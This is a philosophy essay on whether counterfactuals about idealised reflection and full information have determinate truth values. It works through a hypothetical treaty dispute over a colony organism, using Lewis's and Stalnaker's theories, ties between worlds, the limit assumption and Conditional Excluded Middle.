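# The indeterminacy of counterfactuals about reflection and full information

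## What are we asking when we ask what the parties would have concluded?

Some agreements contain a reflection clause, which settles disputes about the agreement's terms by appeal to what the parties would have concluded if they had known everything relevant and had thought about it for long enough. Several theories in moral philosophy similarly identify what is good for a person with what she would want if she were fully informed. Both the clauses and the theories presuppose that the imagined reflection would have ended in one particular way, but philosophers who study conditionals have given reasons to doubt that this is always true.

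Suppose two neighbouring communities agree never to keep sentient beings in misery. They leave "sentient" undefined but, knowing that their descendants may meet creatures nobody has yet thought of, add that any dispute over the word should be settled by what the parties would have concluded with full information and unlimited reflection. Two centuries later, one community keeps a colony organism in conditions that would be wretched for anything able to feel them. The colony learns to avoid injury, but it consists entirely of parts that feel nothing. The neighbours object that anything that learns from injury in this way can suffer, and the keepers reply that nothing made entirely of unfeeling parts can. Both sides agree about every observation anyone has made of the colony, and everyone who signed the agreement is long dead.

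Under the clause, the dispute depends on whether the founders would have reached the verdict that the colony is sentient (S), which is a different question from whether the colony is sentient. How much the two questions differ depends on the clause's purpose. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) discusses David Enoch's comparison with a watch. It makes sense to clean a watch and charge its battery because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and there would be nothing to improve. The communities could treat the founders' imagined reflection as a good watch, as evidence about an independent fact of sentience. Then, if there were no fact about how the reflection would have ended, they would lose one piece of evidence but could look for others. Or they could treat the founders' verdict as what makes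 the colony count as sentient for the purposes of the agreement. Then, without such a fact, the dispute would have no answer. The clause's wording fits the second reading better, because it refers disputes only to the founders' verdict.

Each side now asserts a counterfactual, a conditional about what would have happened if something had been so. The "if" part, called the antecedent, is that the parties had full information and reflected without limit. The consequent is the verdict they would have reached. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) credits David Lewis with the notation A □→ C, which means "if A had been so, C would have been so". Robert Stalnaker, who developed the standard theory at about the same time as Lewis, writes A > C for the same thing. With R for the antecedent here, the neighbours assert R □→ S and the keepers assert R □→ not-S.

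Not-S is true if the founders conclude that the colony feels nothing, but also if they split evenly or reflect for a thousand years and still decline to say. The keepers could therefore claim either that the founders would have judged the colony not to be sentient or, more weakly, that they would not have judged it to be sentient. Which claim they need depends on how the agreement treats creatures whose sentience is in doubt.

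Historians could ask, "If the founders ever discussed colony organisms, what did they conclude?" Minutes and letters might settle that question, because it is about what the founders did. The communities are asking what the founders would have concluded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody killed Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is, as far as anyone knows, false. The communities' question is like the second sentence, so minutes and letters bear on it only by showing what kind of people the founders were.

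Most philosophers explain when such a sentence is true using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. On the most popular analysis, A □→ C is true when C holds in all the closest worlds where A holds. Closeness usually means overall similarity to the actual world. When we ask what would have happened if a glass had dropped, we consider worlds much like ours except that the glass falls, and ignore worlds where bubble wrap also appears around it. In the same way, the communities should consider worlds where the founders are as much like their actual selves as full information and unlimited reflection allow, and check whether all of those worlds end in S. They should ignore worlds where the founders become fully informed but also, for no reason, come to despise all invertebrates.

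### Four ways of lacking an answer

The communities might lack an answer in more than one sense, and two stories that Stalnaker published in 1984 illustrate two of these senses. *Most Counterfactuals are False*, by Alan Hájek, reproduces both stories. In the first, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a fair coin, and someone runs off with it before they can see how it landed. Tweedledee feels certain it landed heads, and Tweedledum feels certain it landed tails. Neither has any reason for his belief, but one of them is right. In the second, the thief takes the coin before anyone tosses it, and the two argue about how it would have landed. Here Stalnaker is little inclined to say that one of them must be right. He thinks neither is right unless some fact makes one of the counterfactuals true.

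The unseen toss had a result, which the thief may even be able to report, but Tweedledee and Tweedledum cannot find out what it was. The dispute over the colony could be like this. Counterfactuals are admittedly odd things to be ignorant of. Stalnaker (1968) described the old empiricist worry that many of them seem to be contingent statements about unrealised possibilities, so evidence ought to bear on them, yet nobody can observe a possibility that never came about. Still, people do find evidence for counterfactuals, and nobody doubts that a dry match would have lit if struck.

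Hájek also imagines the pair quarrelling over a bluish-green car, which one calls blue and the other green. Both can see the car perfectly well, but "blue" is vague and the car is a borderline case. They could settle the quarrel by deciding how to use the word, but not by inspecting the car further. Something similar could happen with the colony. The founders might have concluded that it was "sentient after a fashion", and their descendants would then have to decide whether that counts as S.

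If it is neither true nor false that the coin nobody tossed would have landed heads, and likewise for tails, then both claims are indeterminate. "Heads" and "tails" are already precise, so a ruling on usage wouldn't help, and there is nothing further to discover. The boundary between this kind of indeterminacy and vagueness is not sharp. *Debates over Counterfactual Principles*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Stalnaker traces some indeterminacy in counterfactuals to vagueness in the notion of similarity between worlds. But the source of the indeterminacy still matters in practice. Speakers could agree to tighten an everyday word like "blue", whereas they may have no reason to prefer one way of tightening the ranking of worlds to another.

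Stalnaker's remark that neither of the two is right also leaves open the possibility that both are wrong. Hájek takes this view of the untossed coin. Suppose some of the doors on a street are red and some are not. The claim that every door is red and the claim that every door is some other colour are then both false. Since A □→ C is a claim about all the closest worlds, it could fail in the same way, with S in some of the worlds where the founders reflect and not-S in others.

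Ordinary speakers do not seem to treat the untossed coin like the street. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when people are asked how likely it is that a fair coin nobody ever flips would have landed heads if flipped, most answer 50%. Someone who thought the claim plainly false ought to answer zero. But people would also say 50% about the coin tossed unseen, so the answer fits poorly with Stalnaker's contrast too. People seem to assume that one of the two outcomes is the one that would have come about, and to divide their confidence between them.

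These differences matter to the two communities. If the founders' verdict is merely unknown, it is worth searching the archives, and it may be prudent to treat the colony gently in the meantime. If the difficulty is a vague word, the communities can meet and make it more precise. If R □→ S is indeterminate, the clause yields no ruling and the dispute remains unresolved. If R □→ S and R □→ not-S are both false, the clause does yield a ruling, but the ruling depends on how the drafters phrased the clause, even though the founders' hypothetical opinions are the same under either phrasing. A clause that protects a creature only if the parties would have concluded that it is sentient leaves the colony unprotected, whereas a clause that removes protection only if the parties would not have reached that conclusion leaves the colony protected.

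### Where indeterminacy can enter the clause

One source of indeterminacy is the wording of the antecedent, which mentions "the parties", "full information" and "unlimited reflection". The parties might be the delegates who signed or everybody who lived in the two communities that year. Full information might include only what was discoverable then, or also two centuries of later biology. "Unlimited" could mean as long as they liked, until their opinions stopped changing, or for ever, in which case it is unclear at what point their opinions would count as the result. Quine's well-known example raises a similar problem. If Caesar had been in charge during the Korean War, would he have used the atom bomb or catapults? Either answer can sound right, depending on whether the speakers care about his ruthlessness or his arsenal. A careful drafter could settle some of these questions in advance.

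A drafter could do little about ties, in which two or more worlds where the antecedent holds are equally close to the actual one. For example, the founders might hear first about the colony's learning in one world and first about its unfeeling parts in another, with nothing about the actual founders making either world closer. If the first world ends in S and the second does not, the closest-worlds analysis needs a rule for ties, and its defenders disagree about the rule.

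Objective chance, as opposed to someone's degree of belief, is another source of indeterminacy, and the untossed coin is the pure case. Reflection may also involve chance, for example in whether an argument occurs to someone. If it does, the facts about the founders fix at most how probable S would have been.

An impossible antecedent makes too many counterfactuals true, rather than too few. Standard analyses count "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have eliminated world hunger" as trivially true, because there is no possible world where he squares the circle, and so none where he squares it and people still go hungry. They count "he would not have eliminated world hunger" as true for the same reason. If R were impossible in this way, R □→ S and R □→ not-S would both be true, and both communities would be right. Many philosophers reject this treatment and let some counterfactuals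 with impossible antecedents be false, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, but they then have to say what makes one impossible world closer than another. Critics of full-information theories argue that a person with full information may be impossible, and not just far-fetched like a founder who lives for ten thousand years.

Last, even if the antecedent is possible and carefully worded, we still have to specify a reflection procedure, which is a particular way of informing people and letting them deliberate, with its own order, length, rules and starting state. The founders could reflect alone or in assembly, and they could vote at the end or talk until they all agreed. If procedures that seem equally good lead to different verdicts, the outcome is procedure-dependent. The drafters could close this gap by naming one procedure in the text, but they would then owe their descendants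 an explanation of why they chose it.

### The same question about a person's good

The same issues arise outside agreements. Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, interpreted "ultimate good on the whole for me" as what I should desire if my desires were in harmony with reason and I had only my own existence to consider. He also formulated, but did not finally endorse, the idea that a person's good is what she would desire if she could perfectly foresee, in feeling as well as in intellect, what attaining it would be like. Peter Railton gave this idea its best-known modern form in 1986. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang 2025) restates his account as the claim that something is good for a person if a fully rational and fully informed version of that person would want the actual one to desire it. Railton's example is Lonnie, who feels unwell.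 An informed Lonnie would know that clear liquids will help him and milk will not, so he would want the actual Lonnie to desire clear liquids, which are therefore good for him.

Examples like Lonnie's make the counterfactual look unproblematic. So does the opening example of Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), in which a thirsty man would stop wanting to drink what is in his glass if he learned that it was poison. In both cases only one relevant fact is missing, and every sensible way of supplying it leads to the same desire. The founders' clause would be just as easy to apply if the dispute were about an ordinary dog that one community had mistaken for a machine. The colony's case is harder because the communities already have the facts that seem to matter and disagree about what to make of them.

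Sobel mentions a common complaint against full-information theories, that nobody could know much about what such a highly idealised person would want. A defender can accept this, since people are often ignorant of what is good for them. Indeterminacy is a more serious problem for her, because her theory makes Lonnie's good depend on what the informed Lonnie would want. Where that is indeterminate, so is what is good for him.

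## What happens when several possible worlds are equally close?

If the founders' reflection could just as easily have ended in either verdict, a theory of counterfactuals has to settle whether the two communities' claims are both false or both indeterminate. Stalnaker and Lewis gave different answers. They agreed that a counterfactual is about the closest worlds where its antecedent holds, but disagreed about whether several worlds can tie for closest and whether there is always a closest world.

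Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, began with how people decide whether to believe a conditional. They add the antecedent to what they already believe, change their other beliefs only as far as consistency requires, and check whether they now believe the consequent. To explain when a conditional is true, he replaced the adjusted beliefs with a possible world. A selection function, f, takes an antecedent A and a starting world i and returns a single world, f(A, i), where A holds. The conditional with consequent C is true at i if C is true at f(A, i), and false at i if C is false there.

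The world selected for an antecedent A should differ from the starting world i no more than A requires. If A is true at i, the selection function must select i. Its selections for different antecedents must also fit a single ranking of worlds by their resemblance to i. Many functions meet these conditions. Stalnaker did not expect logic to determine which one to use, and treated the choice as a problem about how people apply conditionals.

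Lewis's theory compares worlds without selecting one. The counterfactual A □→ C is trivially true if A is impossible. Otherwise, it is true if some world where A and C both hold is closer than every world where A holds and C does not. When there are closest A-worlds, this means that C holds in all of them, however many there are.

Stalnaker's function needs exactly one closest A-world whenever A is possible, which requires two assumptions. *What If Bizet and Verdi Had Been Compatriots?* (Shaffer 2016) states the uniqueness assumption as the claim that at most one A-world is minimally different from any given world. The limit assumption is that there is at least one closest A-world whenever A is possible, so A-worlds can't keep getting closer without end. Together they guarantee Conditional Excluded Middle, the principle that either A □→ C or A □→ not-C is true, because C must either hold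 or not hold at the one closest A-world. Lewis rejected both assumptions and Conditional Excluded Middle.

### Bizet and Verdi

The standard example of a tie comes from Quine's 1950 logic textbook. Georges Bizet was French and Giuseppe Verdi was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian, or would Verdi have been French? A world where both are French seems as close to ours as a world where both are Italian. Shaffer notes that either seems closer than a world where both are Nigerian, Australian or Sri Lankan.

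On Lewis's theory, "If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian" is true only if some world where they are compatriots and Bizet is Italian is closer to the actual world than every world where they are compatriots and he is not. The all-Italian and all-French worlds are equally close, so this claim is false, and so is "If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Bizet would not have been Italian." Hannikainen (2011), in *Might-counterfactuals and the principle of conditional excluded middle*, shows how Lewis's rejection of Conditional Excluded Middle follows from both claims being false. Lewis can still say that if the composers had been compatriots, they would have been both French or both Italian, since that holds in both worlds.

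On this treatment, Lewis has to deny both that Bizet would have been Italian and that he would not have been. Mandelkern (2018), in *Talking About Worlds*, points out that even Lewis admitted this sounds like a contradiction. It sounds worse when one adds, as Lewis must, that Bizet nevertheless either would or would not have been Italian.

Stalnaker's function has to return one world, but no fact about the composers determines which. Shaffer reports that Stalnaker admitted uniqueness is an idealisation. Stalnaker's solution was to allow more than one acceptable selection function and to use supervaluation, a method Bas van Fraassen had developed in the 1960s. A sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable function, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise indeterminate. "Bizet would have been Italian" is true on an acceptable function that selects the all-Italian world and false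 on one that selects the all-French world, so it is indeterminate. So is "Bizet would not have been Italian". Yet every acceptable function makes one of the two claims true, so the sentence that joins them with "or" is true.

Supervaluationists hold that an "or" sentence can be true when neither of its parts is, which may seem strange. They also say this about the bluish-green car. Wherever we sensibly draw the line between blue and green, the car falls on one side of it, so "it is blue or green" is true. But neither "it is blue" nor "it is green" is true, because each holds for only some ways of drawing the line.

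Shaffer thinks we can explain the example without any indeterminacy in the meaning of counterfactuals. If we accept that Bizet and Verdi were compatriots, we have to revise our beliefs, and we can do so coherently by supposing either that Bizet was Italian or that Verdi was French. These revisions disturb our other beliefs about equally, whereas supposing that Bizet was Dutch would disturb them more. He thinks this is enough to explain why we cannot choose between the two counterfactuals, and it leaves open whether Conditional Excluded Middle is correct. The explanation is plausible, but it only covers why neither counterfactual is more acceptable than the other, and the communities need to know whether either of their claims is true.

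The claim that two worlds are equally close also depends on the facts, and could be mistaken. In *Illusions of Commutativity*, Todd, Rabern and Schwarz remark that, for all they know, Bizet's parents seriously considered moving to Italy before his birth. If they did, one might hold that the all-Italian world is closer.

### The founders' verdict on both theories

Suppose two worlds are equally close. The founders hear first about the colony's learning in one, which ends in S, and first about its unfeeling parts in the other, which ends in not-S. The table gives the results, with R again as the antecedent of the clause.

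| Claim | Lewis | Stalnaker with supervaluation | If a party has to prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| R □→ S | False | Indeterminate | The neighbours fail |
| R □→ not-S | False | Indeterminate | The keepers fail |
| (R □→ S) or (R □→ not-S) | False | True | Provable only on Stalnaker's theory, and no help to either side |
| R □→ (S or not-S) | True | True | Provable, and no help to either side |
| It is not the case that R □→ S | True | Indeterminate | The keepers succeed on Lewis's theory and fail on Stalnaker's |

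On both theories, the neighbours lose if the agreement requires them to prove that the founders would have judged the colony sentient, and the keepers lose if it requires them to prove R □→ not-S. An arbiter applying either rule does not need to know whether the unproven claim is false or indeterminate, because a party cannot prove either kind of claim.

Lewis's and Stalnaker's theories differ in what a party must show to prove a denial. Suppose the agreement protects every creature unless someone shows that the founders would not have protected it. The keepers might read this as requiring them only to prove the denial of R □→ S for the colony. On Lewis's theory this is easy but establishes little, since a single tied world where S is false makes R □→ S false. On Stalnaker's theory they would have to show that R □→ S is false on every acceptable way of breaking the tie, which requires S to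 be false in all the tied worlds. That would also prove R □→ not-S, so refuting the other side's claim is as hard as proving their own.

An arbiter also could not settle the dispute by elimination, reasoning that the founders would have reached one verdict or the other, that the neighbours have failed to establish theirs, and that the keepers are therefore right. Lewis would reject the first premise if it means that one of the two counterfactuals is true. Stalnaker would accept that their disjunction is true but still reject the conclusion, since failing to prove R □→ S does not show that it is false. Either community would do better to look for evidence that breaks the tie. For example, if the founders' papers showed that they had always examined a creature's behaviour before its anatomy, the world where they hear first about the colony's learning might be closer.

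### Is there always a closest world?

Both stories so far have had closest worlds. Lewis thought that some counterfactuals have none, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his example of a line one inch long. Suppose the line had been longer than an inch. A world where it measures 1.1 inches is less like ours than one where it measures 1.01 inches, which is less like ours than one where it measures 1.001 inches. For every world where the line is longer than an inch, there is a closer one where it is still longer than an inch, so none is closest.

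The simple rule that C must hold in all the closest A-worlds fails when there are no closest A-worlds, because it makes "If the line had been longer than an inch, it would have been a mile long" trivially true. Lewis's own condition avoids this by requiring only that C hold in some A-world and in every A-world at least as close to ours as that one. Under this condition, it is false that the line would have been a mile long, but true that it would have been less than an inch and a half long.

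But Lewis's condition also has an odd consequence. It implies that if the line had been longer than an inch, it would have been less than an inch and a half, less than an inch and a third, less than an inch and a quarter, and so on for ever. No line longer than an inch could satisfy all of these. John Pollock and Hans Herzberger used an observation of this kind to defend the limit assumption. If A would have brought about each of several things, it seems that it would have brought about all of them together, even when there are infinitely many. Applied to the claims about the line, this inference yields the absurd result that if the line had been longer than an inch, it would have been no longer than an inch. Anyone who accepts the inference therefore has to deny at least one of the claims. Lewis, whose theory makes them all true, has to reject the inference, although many philosophers find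 it as plausible for infinitely many consequences as for two.

Reflection clauses face a similar problem if they require only that the founders reflect *longer*. Suppose the founders deliberated for forty days and never discussed colony organisms. If extra time counts as a difference between worlds, then the less time the founders add, the closer the world is to the actual one. On Lewis's theory, if they had reflected longer, they would have added less than a second. Nobody can raise the question of colony organisms and settle it that quickly. It would then be true that if the founders had reflected longer, they would not have concluded that the colony is sentient, or reached any other conclusion that takes more than a moment's thought.

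Reflection may come in steps, such as hearing one more speech. If so, there is a smallest possible addition, and the limit assumption holds. But the closest worlds would still be those where the founders hear only one more speech, which is not what the drafters wanted to ask about.

Asking for *enough* reflection helps only if the clause defines "enough". If it requires ten years, the closest worlds contain barely more than ten years of deliberation, which may be acceptable. If it requires the founders to continue until their opinions stop changing, the closest worlds are, other things being equal, those where their opinions settle soonest. The founders might settle quickly because somebody finds a decisive argument or because they all get tired, and a ranking that penalises only extra time does not distinguish the two.

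Stalnaker replied to Lewis's example of the line that tiny differences do not count towards similarity in most contexts. Where every difference in length does matter, he thought it inappropriate to suppose merely that the line is longer than an inch. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alexander Kocurek observed in 2025 that this could be read as rejecting the example or as admitting that the limit assumption fails in very precise contexts, and Eric Swanson showed in 2012 that a theory can accommodate the example without dropping the assumption. One could, for instance, treat it as indeterminate which slightly longer line we are supposing. Each acceptable selection would pick out one length, so Conditional Excluded Middle would hold on every selection, although no particular length would be the one the line would have had.

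The communities could adopt Stalnaker's reply and declare that the length of the founders' reflection does not affect closeness. Worlds where the founders deliberate for ten, fifty or a thousand years might then be equally close, which removes the bias towards brief reflection but creates new ties. If the founders would judge the colony sentient after ten years and change their minds after fifty, R □→ S is false on Lewis's theory and indeterminate on Stalnaker's.

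Dorr and Mandelkern (2024) and Kocurek (2025) showed that on some formulations of the limit assumption, the logic of conditionals may have no complete set of axioms, so that no list of basic principles and rules would yield every valid inference. That affects what logicians can prove about conditionals in general, but it doesn't change the communities' position.

### Does one of the two counterfactuals have to be true?

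Lewis and Stalnaker agree that neither community's claim is true in a tie, so their remaining disagreement is about Conditional Excluded Middle. Much of the evidence for the principle is that denying a "would" conditional seems to amount to asserting the conditional with the opposite consequent. If someone asks whether a coin would have landed heads had you flipped it, and you answer "No", you seem to be saying that it would not have landed heads. Santorio, in *Conditional Excluded Middle in Informational Semantics*, describes a similar pattern in conditionals about what in fact happened, where moving "not" inside or outside the conditional seems to make no difference to its truth.

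Sentences with "no" and "every" provide stronger evidence for Conditional Excluded Middle. "No student would have passed if they had goofed off" seems equivalent to "Every student would have failed if they had goofed off". The first means that it is false of each student that she would have passed if she had goofed off, while the second means that each student would not have passed if she had. These are equivalent if the principle is valid, and anyone who rejects it has to explain why they seem equivalent.

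Mandelkern illustrates the difficulty with a teacher who promises to toss a coin for any student who goofs off, passing the student on heads and failing her on tails. Suppose nobody goofs off, and for each student heads-worlds and tails-worlds are equally close. On Lewis's theory, it is false of every student that she would have passed if she had goofed off, so it is true that no student would have passed if she had goofed off. But we do not seem to know this from the description of the case. A historian of the two communities would face the same problem. If each founder, reflecting alone, could equally well have come to either view, Lewis's theory implies both that no founder would have judged the colony sentient and that no founder would have failed to judge it sentient.

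Judgements of probability support the same conclusion. Mandelkern starts with a fair coin that nobody flips, where the usual answer is that the probability that it would have landed heads is one half, and then varies the coin's bias. If the odds are two to one for heads, the probabilities that it would have landed heads and that it would have landed tails are two thirds and one third. If the odds are five to four for tails, they are four ninths and five ninths. In each case the two probabilities add up to one, as they should if exactly one of the two claims must be true.

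A critic could say that people are really judging a different claim, that if someone had flipped the fair coin there would have been an even chance of heads. Mandelkern replies that he asked how probable it was that a speaker's words were true, and he finds it implausible that people cannot think about that question. His argument requires only that one half be a reasonable answer for a fair coin, even if some people disagree. One half would not be reasonable for a coin with tails on both sides. Lewis's theory cannot count one half as reasonable for the fair coin when the heads-worlds and tails-worlds are equally close.

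This argument supports Conditional Excluded Middle better than it supports Stalnaker's use of supervaluation. If "it would have landed heads" is indeterminate, then it is not true, and it is hard to see why anyone should be half confident that it is. Mandelkern notes that a different defence of the principle, which he credits to John Hawthorne, fits the probability judgements more easily. On that view, one of the two counterfactuals is true, but we do not know which, and perhaps cannot. The neighbours and the keepers would then be ignorant of a fact about the founders that the founders' characters and surroundings do not settle.

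Todd and colleagues object to facts of this kind. They imagine a hundred indistinguishable fair coins that nobody ever flips. If flipped, each would land heads or tails by chance. If Conditional Excluded Middle is valid and exactly one outcome is true for each coin, there is a complete and correct list of how the coins would have landed. But nothing about the coins or their surroundings explains why one would have landed heads and another tails. The list would consist of what Todd and colleagues call primitive counterfacts, facts about what would have happened that no other facts explain. Physics would be incomplete because it leaves them out, and nobody could discover them.

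Supervaluation avoids these facts, and Todd and colleagues consider it the best way to defend the principle. But it too has a drawback, because a supervaluationist has to reject an inference that most people would make without hesitation, from "either it would have landed heads or it would have landed tails" to "either it is true that it would have landed heads or it is true that it would have landed tails". An arbiter who accepted that the founders would have reached one verdict or the other would find the same kind of inference very natural.

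Todd and colleagues also doubt that the evidence from "not" supports the principle, because many other words behave in the same way. "No student thinks they passed" sounds equivalent to "Every student thinks they failed", but nobody infers that every person has an opinion on every question. A typical two-year-old, for example, has no opinion on whether Homer was a real person. "No one here should leave" sounds equivalent to "Everyone here should stay", but many things are optional. Similarly, nobody supposes that the story of *The Very Hungry Caterpillar* settles exactly how warm it was when the caterpillar ate the pears.

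With words like "should", "it is not the case that you should eat pizza" can seem equivalent to "you should not eat pizza". We can remove this impression by drawing attention to the middle case, where someone can sensibly deny both that you should eat pizza and that you should not. Todd and colleagues think that stressing "would" does the same for counterfactuals. "None of the coins would have landed HEADS" suggests that they would all have landed tails, but the suggestion is weaker in "None of the coins WOULD have landed heads".

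Todd and colleagues suggest an explanation that fits the founders' case well. A counterfactual normally answers the question of what would have happened, which presupposes that some particular thing would have happened. When a speaker denies that a coin would have landed heads, that presupposition remains, so listeners infer tails. Under a reflection clause, the communities likewise have to ask what the founders would have concluded. If Todd and colleagues are right, the clause can make the two verdicts look like the only possibilities even if it is indeterminate what the founders would have concluded.

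They do not claim to have refuted Conditional Excluded Middle, and they leave the argument from probability for later work. That is a considerable gap, because the probabilities in Mandelkern's cases do not depend on how "not" combines with "would". They conclude that a person can deny the principle without breaking the rules of English, and the comparison with "think" and "should" makes that convincing.

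Lewis also argued against Conditional Excluded Middle using claims about what *might* have happened. He defined these as denials that the opposite would have happened. As Hannikainen sets out, this definition and the principle together make "might" and "would" equivalent, which they plainly are not. Defenders of the principle therefore reject the definition.

We also have a logical reason to side with Lewis, because his theory fits bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false. Todd and colleagues ask us to suppose that there had been nothing but a large metal sphere. They cite Lewis and Timothy Williamson for the judgement that it is neither true that the sphere would have been iron nor true that it would have been some other metal. Both claims can be false if we distinguish denying a conditional from denying its consequent. We can then deny that the sphere would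 have been iron without asserting that it would have been something else, so there need be no gap between truth and falsity. Both claims about the founders can be false for the same reason.

Conditional Excluded Middle also clashes with an inference that usually seems valid. From "If the left or the right switch were up, the light would be on", most people would infer that the light would be on if the left switch were up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Fabrizio Cariani and Simon Goldstein (2020) on the clash, and illustrates it with an example adapted from Malte Willer (2025). An urn contains ninety gold coins, ten silver coins and one plastic coin, and only the gold coins win. Someone says that if John were to draw a gold or silver coin, he would win. A listener who takes this to cover both kinds of coin will call it false, since he would lose with a silver one. She will also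 call it false that he would lose, since he would win with a gold one. Conditional Excluded Middle requires one of the two claims to be true, and its defender can say that "he would win" is ninety per cent likely, because ninety of the hundred gold and silver coins are gold. The choice between these readings would matter for a clause that said "if the parties had reflected alone or in assembly". If the clause is taken to cover both cases, R □→ S requires that the founders would reach S alone and would also reach it in assembly.

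The principle would give the communities an answer in a tie only if Hawthorne's version of it is right. One of the two counterfactuals would then be true, and there would be a correct way to apply the founders' clause to the colony. But if the tied worlds really are equally close, no letter or minute could show which counterfactual is true. The thief could tell Tweedledee and Tweedledum how the unseen toss landed, but the communities have no such witness, because in their case nobody tossed the coin.

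## What is held fixed when we imagine the parties better informed?

Stalnaker and Lewis both start from a ranking of worlds by closeness, and their dispute about ties doesn't settle where that ranking comes from. The antecedent of a counterfactual settles very little by itself. To suppose that the founders knew everything relevant about colony organisms, we have to hold some facts about the founders fixed and let others change, and their verdict may depend on which facts we hold fixed.

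Nelson Goodman ran into this problem in the 1940s. He proposed, roughly, that a counterfactual is true when its consequent follows from the antecedent together with the laws of nature and some further facts. For example, if someone had struck a certain dry match, it would have lit, because the match was dry, there was oxygen around it, and dry matches light when struck in oxygen. But another fact is that the match did not light. If we keep that fact and give up the dryness, we can derive that if someone had struck the match, it would not have been dry. Goodman therefore had to restrict the further facts to those cotenable with the antecedent, meaning those that would still have held if the antecedent had been true. But that condition is itself a counterfactual, so the account is circular.

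Edgington (2008) observes in *Counterfactuals* that every theory of these conditionals faces the problem of what to hold fixed, though under different names. For Goodman it is the problem of cotenability, and for Lewis it is the problem of closeness. On her own theory, a conditional expresses how probable the consequent is on the supposition of the antecedent, and the problem is which probabilities to use.

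People can disagree about even a simple counterfactual if they hold different facts fixed. Rieger (2017), in *Was Quine right about subjunctive conditionals?*, discusses J. L. Mackie's example of someone saying of a wet match, "If you had struck that match it would not have lit." This is true if we hold fixed that the match was wet, but false if we instead hold fixed the striker's good sense, since a person who knows about matches would have dried it first.

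### Who chooses what stays the same?

In the case of Caesar and the atom bomb, Quine held that what we keep fixed depends on the speaker's purpose. We have to guess from the point of the story whether to preserve Caesar's ruthlessness or his arsenal. Quine thought we were more likely to hear the sentence about the bomb, but only because it fits a lesson that a speaker might want to teach.

Lewis accepted much of this. He compared similarity between worlds to similarity between cities, which is also vague. Whether Seattle resembles San Francisco more than it resembles Los Angeles depends on how much weight one gives to climate, architecture or politics. These weights can differ between people, and may be indeterminate even for one person on one occasion. But he thought ordinary usage fixes the weights roughly, so that many counterfactuals are true on every permissible weighting. He conceded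 that some are too vague for serious use.

Stalnaker similarly replied to Mackie that the sentence about the wet match may have no truth conditions on its own, but a speaker can still say something definite by uttering it in a definite context. Rieger answers that we can usually restate a sentence like "I am hungry" without relying on context, by supplying a name and a time, whereas what a speaker holds fixed in a counterfactual can be too complicated to spell out.

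The two communities are worse placed than people in conversation because they cannot ask the founders what they meant. The founders may also have signed for different reasons, and the neighbours and keepers now read the clause with opposite purposes. The best evidence of a shared purpose is the clause itself. Its drafters wanted to protect creatures that nobody had yet thought of, which suggests holding fixed what the founders cared about and correcting what they did not know. This approach is sensible, and it is enough for Lonnie, who wants to feel better and is ignorant only about milk. It is harder to apply when people's ignorance has shaped what they care about.

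### Nixon's button

Lewis at first said little about which similarities matter, and Kit Fine objected in 1975 that the obvious ones give wrong answers. It seems true, or we can imagine it to be, that if Nixon had pressed the button there would have been a nuclear holocaust. But since there has been no holocaust, a world where Nixon presses the button and a wire fails is much more like ours than a world where the missiles launch. If closeness is overall resemblance, it follows that there would have been no holocaust if Nixon had pressed the button.

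Lewis replied in 1979 with an ordering of what matters to similarity, in which each item counts for more than those below it:

1. avoiding big, widespread and varied violations of the laws of nature;
2. making as large as possible the region of space and time that matches the actual world exactly;
3. avoiding even small, local violations of law;
4. securing approximate similarity in particular facts, which has little or no importance.

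Suppose the laws are deterministic and Nixon never pressed the button. To imagine that he did, it is better to keep history the same until shortly before the press and then allow a small violation of law, perhaps a few extra neurons firing in his brain. After that, events follow the laws and the missiles launch. The alternative is to change the past all the way back, which breaks no law but leaves no part of history that matches ours exactly.

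A second small violation could stop the signal in the wire. The resulting world would look much like ours but would not match it exactly, since Nixon would remember pressing the button and his fingerprint would be on it. This approximate similarity counts for too little to justify the second violation. Restoring an exact match would take a big and varied violation to remove every trace of the press. The closest worlds are therefore those where the missiles fly, and Fine's counterfactual is true.

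As Rieger stresses, Lewis had no independent argument for the ordering. He worked backwards from counterfactuals he already took to be true, and he offered the result only as a default that context could override. The method is reasonable when everyone agrees about the example, as they do about Nixon, but it is of little use to the communities, who have no agreed verdict about the founders.

Edgington gives a case where the default fails. Her car breaks down on the way to the airport, and she tells the mechanic that if she had caught her plane she would be halfway to Paris. The mechanic, who has heard on the radio that the plane crashed, replies that she would be dead. The crash was a rare chance event that happened after she would have boarded, and her boarding would not have affected it. Lewis's default would give the crash little or no weight, yet the mechanic seems to be right. Edgington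 concludes that we should hold fixed later facts that bear on the outcome, provided they are causally independent of the antecedent.

For the communities, we also need to hold fixed a later fact, that the colony exists. If it exists only because of some chance mutation long after the founders died, then many worlds that branch off in the founders' time contain no such creature to discuss. But Edgington's proviso is difficult to apply here, because people who reflected for centuries with full information would have altered farming, medicine and settlement, and few later facts would be independent of that.

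### The founders' pity and their standard of proof

Lewis's ordering gives some guidance when the imagined change is small. If we ask what the founders would have concluded after hearing one more witness, we can keep their history as it was, add the witness, and let events unfold. Full information is a much larger change, if it is possible at all. Either the knowledge appears suddenly in every founder's head, which is a widespread violation of the laws of nature, or the founders acquire it over centuries of study and live far longer than humans can. Lewis designed the ordering for events like pressing a button, and it does not obviously favour either scenario.

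Suppose the records show that the founders quickly pitied anything that shrank from injury, had ordinary memories, and were loyal to their own communities. Suppose the records also show that their courts required someone to point to an organ that did the feeling before accepting that a creature could feel. Each of these could stay the same or change as the founders learn more.

| Trait | If it stays as it was | If it changes with the information |
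|---|---|---|
| Temperament | They keep pitying the colony, whatever they learn about its parts | Long study cools their pity |
| Culture | They ask for an organ of feeling, and the colony has none | They come to see the courts' rule as a product of crude anatomy |
| Memory capacity | A few vivid cases decide the matter | They compare every known creature at once |
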